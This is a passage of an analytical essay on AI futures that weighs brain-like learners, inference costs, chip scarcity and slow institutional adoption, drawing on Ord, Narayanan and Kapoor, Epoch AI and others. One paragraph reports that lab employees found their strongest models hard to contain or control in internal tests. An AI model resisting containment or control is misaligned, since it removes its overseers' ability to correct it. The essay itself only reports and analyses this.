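Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects superintelligence to come from a new, brain-like algorithm rather than from language models, and with very little warning. He thinks the first impressive version of this algorithm might be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away from superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence.

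He argues that even a weak language model can be useful because it copies text from people who knew what they were doing. A system that has to work everything out for itself looks useless until its learning algorithm is nearly complete, and by then little research remains. If he is right, there will be no long period in which general learners are mediocre apprentices. His earlier post *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* explores the related possibility that human intelligence is explained by a learning algorithm that people could understand but have not yet found. He presents this as a working assumption that he doesn't fully believe.

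One objection is that somebody would already have found such a profitable method. Byrnes concedes that technologies with enormous profit potential rarely see sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he points to a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. Critics also point out that it took years of research to make modern language models work well, even though their core can be explained in about 30 pages. They add that developers could combine a new method with imitation or with existing language models, which would make it useful earlier and its progress more gradual. And Byrnes's estimate counts research effort, but a finished algorithm would still have to get experience from somewhere.

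In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) responds to people who say that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He estimates the wait for one using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer, the design behind language models, is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine more years. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years.

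Under Lindy's Law, after t years without a comparable advance, the chance of waiting at least s more years is t / (t + s). Alexander's main point is that the wait therefore has a one-in-four chance of being no longer than t / 3, which is three years for the next transformer and about five for the next deep learning. But the same formula gives a one-in-four chance of waiting longer than 3t, or 27 and 48 years. Alexander treats Lindy's Law as an upper bound, because the number of AI researchers is growing rapidly and AI will soon contribute. The result also depends on which past advances count as comparable.

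He adds that a new method would spread faster than the transformer did. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, whereas today's laboratories already have huge amounts of computing power to give to a promising idea. This is a good argument about learners limited by computing power, but it is weaker for learners limited by experience, because some experience, such as the result of a harvest, takes just as long to arrive however many chips a laboratory has.

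### Learning from language models

The learner's ignorance is the least convincing part of the scenario. A general learner could presumably learn to read, and it could learn from text without waiting for events to happen. Ten thousand books of 100,000 words each contain a billion words. Reading them nonstop at 250 words a minute would take nearly eight years, but a machine that read 100 times faster would finish in about a month. The developer would have to do this only once, because copies of the machine would keep what it had learned.

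Instead of reading the books, the learner could ask a language model questions or practise on exercises that the model writes and marks. A developer might refuse these shortcuts on principle. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", and Silver and Sutton warn that an agent trained on human thinking may inherit human errors. But a company trying to sell a legal assistant would have little reason to make it rediscover contract law, and any company that did so would lose customers to a rival that let its learner study existing legal texts.

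Experience would still matter most in skilled physical work and in jobs that depend on local knowledge, because reading cannot teach the feel of a tight bolt or a private firm's unwritten habits. But for much office work, a learner that could consult a language model would start with the knowledge of a well-read trainee.

Existing models could also become continual learners. In the simulated humanoid test, they were already improving through practice by keeping notes and code from earlier runs. If developers gave such models a dependable long-term memory, the models could add to their existing knowledge of law, medicine and accounting, and an employer would have to teach them only its own ways of working. The employer might have to repeat this with each new model, since what a copy learned in a year at one office would not automatically carry over.

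## General AI that costs too much to use outside the laboratories

In this scenario, the system already knows how to do each job, unlike a general learner, which has to be taught. But an hour of its work costs far more than an hour of a person's. A laboratory might announce a model that can do nearly any office job for $5,000 an hour. A drug company might rent it for a week to design a molecule, while accountancy firms would keep hiring graduates.

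The cost barrier would last only if the price of running general AI started far above wages and then fell slowly, or if there were too few chips to run many copies. AI prices are falling fast, so a gap of a few years between the laboratories and the wider economy looks much more plausible than a permanent one.

### Why running cost matters more than training cost

A developer can spread the cost of training over every customer. If training costs $10 billion and customers use the model for 10 billion hours, training adds $1 to the price of each hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, apply the same reasoning to a training bill of $700 billion, about three times the cost of the Apollo moon programme. This would add only around $10 an hour if one model did tens of billions of hours of work. The cost of running the model does not shrink in this way.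 If an hour of work takes $1,000 of computing, it costs about that much however many customers the developer has.

In 2024, OpenAI's o1 showed that a model could do better by reasoning for longer before it answered, without a bigger training run. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, uses the rule of thumb that ten times as much computation per task is equivalent to about five times as much pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Either route may lead to the same ability, but the developer pays for extra training once, whereas users pay for extra reasoning on every task.

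The chips used to train a model can then run many copies of it, perhaps millions. If each copy needs 100 times as much computation, only 1% as many can run when the model is ready. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, suggests that the first human-level systems could cost more than the people they might replace. Safety researchers could then study them, and world leaders could see them at work, before they changed the economy. High running costs would also limit the use of a stolen model, because the thief would have to pay them too. Ord also expects models that anyone can download to become somewhat less important.

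### What agents cost by the hour

In December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run the most expensive version of its o3 model on the ARC-AGI puzzles, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) report in *The Price of Progress*. That version used about 10,000 times as much computation as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. The price is now out of date, but long reasoning still costs money, and agents add to the expense. An agent rereads the record of its work as it goes, so on a long task it may read far more than it writes. A team of ten agents costs at least ten times as much per hour as one, and its members also have to read each other's messages.

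Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), compared the cost of AI agents with human wages. Using METR's tests on software tasks, he divided what an agent spent on each task by the time a person would need, so $20 spent on a two-hour task would be $10 an hour. A human engineer cost $120 an hour. At their most economical, xAI's Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour and o3 cost $40. Near the limit of their ability, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350, for tasks that o3 would fail half the time. Ord compared such record-setting agents to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but not what is practical.

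He warned that METR had only estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, and that its estimates might be several times too high. His method may also overstate costs, because it divides the budget a model needs to reach a given task length by that length, but the budget also has to cover the longer tasks that the model sometimes completes.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises another objection. If one agent costs $10 to run on a one-hour task and its successor costs $80 on an eight-hour task, the hourly cost is the same. AI becomes less competitive only if its cost rises relative to the cost of a human doing the same work.

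Unreliability could create a more stubborn barrier, according to *Agent economics*, a rough model that builds on Ord's work. An agent that fails at a constant rate has a half-life, h, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. At twice that length, it succeeds a quarter of the time. If it starts again after every failure, a task of t hours takes 2^(t/h) attempts on average. When the agent costs c per hour of task length and a person costs w, the agent is cheaper only if:

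- c × 2^(t/h) < w, which means t < h × log₂(w/c)

An agent that costs a hundredth of the human wage is therefore worth using on tasks up to 6.6 half-lives long. Making it ten times cheaper raises that limit by only 3.3 half-lives, whereas doubling the half-life doubles the limit. *Agent economics* concludes that only a longer half-life matters much, and that this requires a breakthrough in continual learning. But METR's estimates of the half-life rose from minutes to about 12 hours in the two years to February 2026 without such a breakthrough. The formula also assumes that an agent loses all its progress when it fails, but agents that save finished steps can avoid much of that loss.

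### The $25-an-hour requirement

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count AGI as transformative only if it can do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour, including computing, a share of the training cost and a robot body where the job needs one. They deliberately chose a high figure, above what nine in ten of the world's workers earn.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their estimate of the computing AGI would need on the human brain. Ajeya Cotra had earlier put the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, assuming that each of its 10¹⁵ connections fires about once a second and each firing counts as one operation. They multiply this by about 1,000, because imitating one neuron takes an artificial network of about 1,000 units. They multiply it again by about 100, because a neuron is always computing whether to fire, even when it doesn't. The result is 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second.

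The H100, Nvidia's top AI chip in 2023, performed about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour per chip, one AGI worker would then need 100,000 to a million chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. On Cotra's estimate, it would need one chip and cost $2.50 an hour.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that the cost had to fall about 100,000-fold by 2043. They expected better hardware to contribute a factor of 10 to 100, so the rest had to come from AGI that needed much less computation than a brain. They had little idea how much it would need, so they spread their probability evenly over ten ranges, from less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's computation to more than 100,000 times as much. Combining this with their hardware forecast, they estimated a 16% chance of meeting the requirement, the lowest probability among the ten steps in their forecast.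 This estimate assumes that somebody has already invented AGI and a way for it to learn quickly.

Hardware has since improved faster than they expected. They extended a trend of about 27% a year, which gave a 38-fold improvement over fifteen years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which would give a roughly 400-fold improvement over fifteen years. But three years is a short record, and the gains came in spurts as buyers moved to new generations of chips.

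### Fifty physics problems and a broken signature scheme

The computing requirement also looks lower than it did in 2023, at least for some work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right for $116.28, or $2.33 per problem. If a problem takes an expert eight hours, the AI cost 29 cents per hour of expert work.

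At the 2023 price, $2.33 would rent one H100 for 56 minutes, enough for about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. On Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' lower estimate, a brain performs about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in eight hours. Astra may therefore have needed only about a millionth as much computation as a physicist's brain, well inside the lowest of the ten ranges. This comparison is very rough, because we can't determine how much computation a model uses from its price, and a calculation is only part of a physicist's job.

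A better model may also need less reasoning. Astra wrote 0.92 million tokens (word fragments) across the 50 problems. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model that anyone can download, wrote 23 million and solved 27. It still cost less per correct answer, $1.39 compared with $2.37 for Astra, but the lower price is little help to a customer who needs one of the other 22 answers.

Discoveries can cost much more. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview attacked HAWK, a digital signature scheme and candidate US standard that experts had designed to resist quantum computers. The attack cut the work of recovering a key in the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Several AI agents worked together, with occasional guidance from one researcher. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took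 about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, or about $1,700 an hour.

That is 67 times the $25 limit, but the limit applies to an hour of human work, and the 60 hours is how long a group of agents took. At $25 an hour, $100,000 would pay for 4,000 hours of human work, or about two years of one person's time. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. If one of them would have needed more than 4,000 hours to find it, the attack already met the requirement. At the $120 an hour that Ord used for an engineer, the AI would cost the same as about 830 hours of human work.

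Some expert calculations are thus already cheap. The expensive work is original research, and a buyer may be willing to pay $100,000 for an answer. This is nearly the opposite of an AI that is too expensive for ordinary jobs. However, Chandra and colleagues expect more advanced physics problems to need greater resources. In their experience, agents are also poor at switching to a related question when the original proves too hard. Many ordinary jobs need similar judgement, and nobody yet knows how much an hour of it will cost when AI provides it.

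### How long a price barrier could last

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025, with better algorithms accounting for about a factor of 3. Meanwhile, the cost of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were bigger and produced longer chains of reasoning. Both trends can hold because each new ability is expensive at first but soon becomes cheaper.

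Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, gives the same range of 5 to 10. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the FrontierMath problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell by about two-thirds in eight months, equivalent to a fivefold fall each year.

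The table shows how many years different starting prices would take to fall to $25 an hour. The last column assumes that only chips improve, at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year.

| Starting price per hour | Price falls tenfold a year | Fivefold a year | Threefold a year | Chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,667 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 10.5 |
| $250,000 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 | 23 |
| $2.5 million | 5.0 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 29 |

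Even an AGI that cost $250,000 an hour would become affordable within nine years if prices fell by two-thirds each year. Cost could keep AGI inside laboratories for decades only if the starting price were very high and algorithms almost stopped improving.

Epoch AI gives some reasons why the decline in prices might slow. Models below a certain size may never make capable general agents, however developers train them. Small models distilled from large ones also seem more brittle and tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so the measured trend may overstate how quickly useful work is getting cheaper. Competition also contributed to the recent decline, but companies can cut their profit margins only so far.

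### A shortage of chips

Even if computing for AGI cost less than $25 an hour, customers might have to pay more. When chips are scarce, laboratories can sell to the highest bidder or keep the chips for their own research.

At $2.50 per chip, $1,667 would rent about 670 H100s for an hour. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. It could support about 2,200 projects like the HAWK attack at once, or between one and fifteen of the brain-scale workers that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagined.

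The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If available capacity grew at that rate, and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the number of projects could grow from those 2,200 to 100 million in a little over five years. With the same algorithmic progress and chips that improved by 49% a year, the cost of each project would fall from $1,667 an hour to $25 in under three years. AGI would then be cheap to run but still scarce for another two or three years.

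Anthropic is already short of computing power. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times that of a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. But the revenue shows that customers can afford today's public models for at least some of their work.

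### Models that stay inside for other reasons

The laboratories have much stronger models than the ones they sell, but they seem to hold them back mainly for safety rather than cost. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. In internal tests, the companies had found these models hard to contain or control. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

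A laboratory that withheld a model because of its cost would behave differently from one that withheld it for safety. If the model were safe but expensive, the laboratory could sell it to the few firms that could afford it, and find more customers as the cost fell. If the model were dangerous, a responsible laboratory would refuse to sell it even to a rich customer, and would still refuse if chips became cheaper. Both motives can also apply at once, since a laboratory that is short of chips loses less by holding back a model that would use many of them.

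*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that Mythos Preview was still unreleased when Anthropic published the HAWK attack. Many companies could afford $100,000 for such a project, so running cost alone is unlikely to explain why Anthropic held the model back.

### Discoveries that leave the laboratory

High running costs limit how much work an AGI can do for customers, but they limit discoveries much less. As with training, somebody pays for a discovery once, and then any number of people can use it.

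On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of several systems meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results, which include a much faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm does not break the current US standards, but it expected the attack to improve. The designers of HAWK, a cryptographic scheme, withdrew it the day after Anthropic published an attack on it, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

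Two days later, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the counterexample, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). Mathematicians can use the result without access to the model.

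A budget of $10 billion a year would pay for 100,000 projects like the HAWK attack at $100,000 each. If they all succeeded, people might struggle to check the results. In the same research programme, Claude took a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Checking 100,000 results a year at that rate would occupy about 17,000 researchers full time. Computer-checked proofs avoid much of this work in mathematics, but new drugs and materials still need physical tests.

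Discoveries alone could still push economic growth above its historical trend, much as the AI scientist does in Karnofsky's example of transformative AI without AGI. But people would go on doing most kinds of work, so the change would be narrower than a general-purpose transformation.

An expensive AGI could also help to design a cheaper successor. Forethought's essay gives the similar example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The program played better when its neural network guided a search through possible moves, but searching took much more computation. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, so that it played better even without searching, and repeated the process. A laboratory might likewise let an expensive AGI reason at length and then train a cheaper model on its conclusions.

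If this doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms would become nine times as efficient each year instead of three times. With chips still improving by 49% a year, the cost would fall from $1,667 to $25 an hour in 1.6 years instead of 2.8. But as of October 2026, Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up from AI in its own progress. Research on efficiency would also compete for the same scarce chips.

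Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubt that even superhuman chip designers could quickly overcome the physical limits on energy efficiency. They estimate that electricity for a million H100s costs about $100,000 an hour. Better algorithms can avoid that problem by needing fewer chips, and a laboratory with an expensive AGI would have a strong commercial reason to look for them. If it found them and still kept the model to itself, cost would no longer explain why the AGI wasn't used outside the laboratory.

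## Capable AI that is adopted slowly

In this scenario, most employers can afford capable AI but take decades to benefit much from it. A hospital might buy a system that writes excellent referral letters. It would then spend a year on privacy checks, another on training staff, and much longer working out how its clinics should run when staff no longer have to type the letters. If most employers moved at this pace, AI could be in every office by 2035 and still add very little to measured economic growth.

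Adoption would stay slow only if organisations kept changing at roughly their historical pace and AI could neither bypass them nor speed them up. Plenty of historical evidence supports the first assumption. The second is harder to defend, because no earlier technology could answer its users' questions or write the software that connected it to a firm's records.

### Four stages between a model and its effects

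The fullest account of this future is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet. Such technologies can be very powerful, but people stay in control of them and adopt them gradually. A better model changes the economy only after someone turns it into a product, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws change around it.

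Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference, gave each stage its own example, measure and speed limits.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps its users | Unreliability, and the work of finishing a product |
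| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

AI methods can improve suddenly, but applications usually take longer because a model that works most of the time is not yet reliable enough to be a product. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of driverless cars used a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and improving the software, but they needed more than two decades because a crash does far more harm than a lost game. Many organisations also never write down much of what their staff know, so developers may have to learn it again in each industry and sometimes in each firm.

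Benchmarks mostly do not measure this work. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written a paper that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind accuracy.

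Early adoption depends on individual habits, which change slowly but fairly predictably. Adaptation is less predictable because many people have to agree to it. For example, American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

Delays at a late stage, such as adoption, can also slow the earlier stages. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI 2027*, a forecast in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from a feedback loop between research and everyday use. If they are right, AI will improve more slowly when customers are slow to adopt it, because developers will learn less about where their products fail.

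### Why safety-critical uses move slowest

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most of the institutions involved still relied on decades-old statistical methods, usually a simple regression on a few hand-picked facts, and none used a transformer.

One reason for this caution is that complex models can fail in ways that testing does not reveal. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. In the test data, the tool could therefore rely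 partly on a diagnosis that a doctor had already made. That clue was missing when the tool had to warn doctors before they suspected sepsis themselves.

Regulation also slows adoption. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk systems. California's freeway ban on Waymo shows that regulators will restrict even a system with a good average record. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to remain the norm wherever mistakes have serious consequences, though they accept that excessive rules could produce a "runaway bureaucracy".

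### What electrification required

Their main historical example comes from the economist Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years.

A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners began by replacing the engine with a big electric motor and keeping everything else. The machines still had to stand where the shaft could reach them, so the savings were small. The large gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the whole factory as a production line. This required new buildings and new ways of controlling the work. It also gave workers more autonomy, and employers had to hire and train them differently. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so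 each industry had to experiment.

An office that adds a chatbot to every step of an old approval process is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with one big electric motor but kept the same layout. The letters get written faster, but the same five people still sign them in the same order. The firm would save more by dropping the signatures it doesn't need.

The example is better evidence that there will be a delay than that the delay will last 40 years. A factory owner had good reason to wait until the old building wore out, whereas an insurer can change its software without replacing its building. But the insurer still has to find a better way to organise the work and persuade its staff to accept it, and software doesn't obviously make either step quicker.

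### A delayed transformation

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have large effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called AI a transformative technology "on the scale of the industrial revolution". He expects the jobs of the future to be radically different, with people spending much of their working time specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. He compares this change to the move away from manual labour.

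Narayanan doubts, however, that AI will quickly eliminate whole professions. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Official projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan notes that nobody has identified an ability that explains this, and suggests that a job may be more than a set of tasks.

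Whether slow adoption prevents a general-purpose transformation or only postpones one depends on the size of the eventual effect. Suppose AI eventually doubles output per person. If that takes ten years, it adds 7.2 percentage points to annual growth, which would be obvious. If it takes 40 years, it adds 1.7 points. American output per person has grown by about 2% a year for well over a century, so even the slower doubling would nearly double the growth rate. But that long-run trend already includes the benefits of electricity and computers. If AI mainly supplies the next few decades of ordinary improvement, as those technologies once did, growth could stay near its historical rate even as work changed greatly.

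### Clarifications and the results of 2026

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* answered the many readers who had taken "normal" to mean unimportant. It argued that normal technologies can have large and surprising effects, as cars and social media did. Narayanan and Kapoor also found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. Their argument does not depend on capabilities ceasing to improve, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change how much anyone believes it.

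The theory is consistent, but it is hard to test early because the evidence that could count against it is mostly economic and arrives late. On this view, even the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 is almost no evidence of how soon AI will change accountancy.

Their position on self-improving AI has shifted. The guide argued that AI able to improve itself would still face outside obstacles that better design could not remove, and acknowledged only in a footnote that such self-improvement would make the whole thesis more likely to be wrong. By July 2026, Narayanan was saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

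In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) separated their economic argument from misuse. Criminals can benefit from AI without first redesigning their procedures as a bank must, so some harms could arrive well before most of the benefits. They were replying to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, in which the journalist Thompson (2026) accepted their view of jobs and growth but worried more about the dangers. By their account, he pointed to average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising pay and employment in occupations that had seemed vulnerable. Unemployment has stayed low since then, though partly because people left the labour force.

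The same newsletter questioned Google's announcement in May that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noted that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, that simple operating systems are a common student project with public examples to copy, and that Google had not released the code. But they accepted that agents can now work for very long periods without getting stuck.

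By November, they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research group, STABL, which will study the obstacles between AI and its effects. They think AI is progressing rapidly on tasks with easily checked answers, and that the gap between these and open-ended tasks is widening. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

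They also criticised people who defend every obstacle. Although they predict slow adoption, they would like some of it to go faster. If clinical trials will delay the drugs that AI discovers, they want to know whether anyone can make trials faster. Their examples of unhelpful resistance include opposition to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI.

### Trying AI, using it regularly and relying on it

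People who disagree about how quickly AI is spreading often cite different measures. The figures below are all for the United States.

| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who used generative AI | 40% | August 2024 |
| Share of working hours spent using it | 0.5% to 3.5% | August 2024 |
| Workers who had ever used AI at work | 50% | End of 2025 |
| Workers who used it daily | 13% | End of 2025 |
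| Firms that used AI (Census Bureau) | 17% | March 2026 |

A person who asked a chatbot for one recipe counts as a user, as does a programmer who uses AI all day, which explains most of the gap between the first two rows. The later worker figures show the same pattern. Suppose the 13% of workers who use AI daily spend an hour of an eight-hour day on it, and the 37% who have tried it but don't use it daily spend an hour a week. Workers would then be using AI for about 2.6% of all working hours, even though half of them have used it.

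The share of firms that use AI is low partly because the Census Bureau's survey represents all firms, and most firms are small. A three-person plumbing business that doesn't use AI counts as much as a company with 50,000 staff that does. Employees may also use AI without their employer deciding to adopt it.

The 2024 study that produced the hours estimate also put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each figure is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, which amounts to assuming that an hour of work with AI produces 25% more than an hour without it. At that rate, if every American worker used AI for an hour a day, there would be a one-time rise in productivity of about 3%.

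The share of working hours that people spend using AI has become a worse measure of adoption since 2024. An engineer who spends ten minutes instructing agents that then work all night counts as using AI for only ten minutes. As agents do longer tasks, that share could stay small even as AI comes to do a large share of the work.

People also don't always use the capabilities they have access to. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This supports their point that habits change slowly, but it also shows that a developer can sometimes increase use by changing a default, without waiting for habits to change.

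Daily life seems to have changed less than office work, though the two accounts cited here are impressions rather than measurements. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life", and thinks society now resists change more than in earlier technological revolutions. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a historians' conference that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

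### When institutions refuse

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

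Neither capability nor price explains these bans, since free chatbots can already do much of the work that schools set. The bans slow schools' adaptation to AI more than they limit private use. A pupil in Los Angeles can still open a chatbot at home, but teachers cannot redesign lessons around a tool that their pupils are not allowed to use in class. Experiments in how schools should use AI therefore have to happen elsewhere. A district can lift a ban in a day, but developing new lessons and exams and training teachers could then take years.

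### How AI could spread faster than electricity

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the wrong users, because the boldest users set the pace of adoption. A hospital needs meetings, a contract worth millions and training sessions to adopt a sepsis predictor, while a doctor can get a second opinion by typing a treatment plan into ChatGPT and asking what the plan overlooks. General AI resembles a human assistant closely enough to fit into existing work, so people use it without waiting for their institutions, and sometimes against company policy.

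The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, often for jobs like transcribing notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The 76% and 12% figures are too far apart to describe the same behaviour, and neither measures how often doctors consulted a chatbot or whether its answers changed how they treated patients.

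The two sides also disagree about ChatGPT's first 100 million users. Narayanan and Kapoor see them as curious early adopters, and note that the total had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. The slowdown did not last, and more than a billion people now use AI, four years after ChatGPT's release. AI reached them through phones and computers they already owned, whereas electricity required new power stations and wiring. This growth is strong evidence that individuals adopt AI quickly, but much weaker evidence about organisations.

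*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, makes a similar argument about the choice of comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI with the personal computer. The critique instead compares it with social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread in years rather than decades. It adds that surveys of adults miss businesses that connect AI directly to their own software, and probably miss the heaviest individual users too. The point about surveys is a good one. The smartphone comparison is weaker, because people could start using a phone without their colleagues having to reorganise their work.

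The critique concedes a lot about timing, judging Narayanan and Kapoor "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Its main objection is that slow institutions reveal nothing about the technology itself. It argues that earlier inventions helped people act on their ideas, whereas AI can take over the thinking, so the eventual change could be unlike any before it even if it starts slowly. This argument is about how the delay ends and is compatible with a long delay.

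AI can also help firms adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that products still need a great deal of hand-written code, such as social media recommendation systems, which can run to a million lines. The critique replies that AI wrote about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Cheaper programming should shorten the application stage considerably, since AI could build the connections to a firm's old databases. But it would not settle who is liable for a mistake or which department loses staff. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to help with such problems too, by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Officials and voters would still have to agree, and the recent votes against data centres suggest that many would not.

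The group's most important reply is that AI progress may not depend on most adopters. In *AI 2027*, the decisive users are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories can use a new model the day they finish it, with few rules to slow them down. If this sped up AI research enough, schools and hospitals could lag for years without delaying the next breakthrough. The argument avoids nearly every obstacle that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. However, it depends on a large acceleration in research, which Google DeepMind had not seen by October 2026.

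In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) reduces the whole dispute to whether AI will be able to do everything people can, including managing other AIs. If it can, a new company could put AI in almost every role from the start and would have no existing organisation to rebuild. The economy could then change even if existing firms did not adapt, because they could lose their customers to new ones. An accountancy start-up might win clients this way within a few years. Hospitals and school districts are much harder to displace, since governments license, fund or run most of them.

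## Capable AI held back by the tasks it cannot do

In this scenario, organisations adopt capable AI and rearrange their work around it, yet the economy grows only slightly faster than before. A housebuilder might let AI draw the plans, order the materials and answer buyers' emails within minutes. The firm would still need bricklayers, dry weather and an inspector's signature, so it would finish only a few more houses a year.

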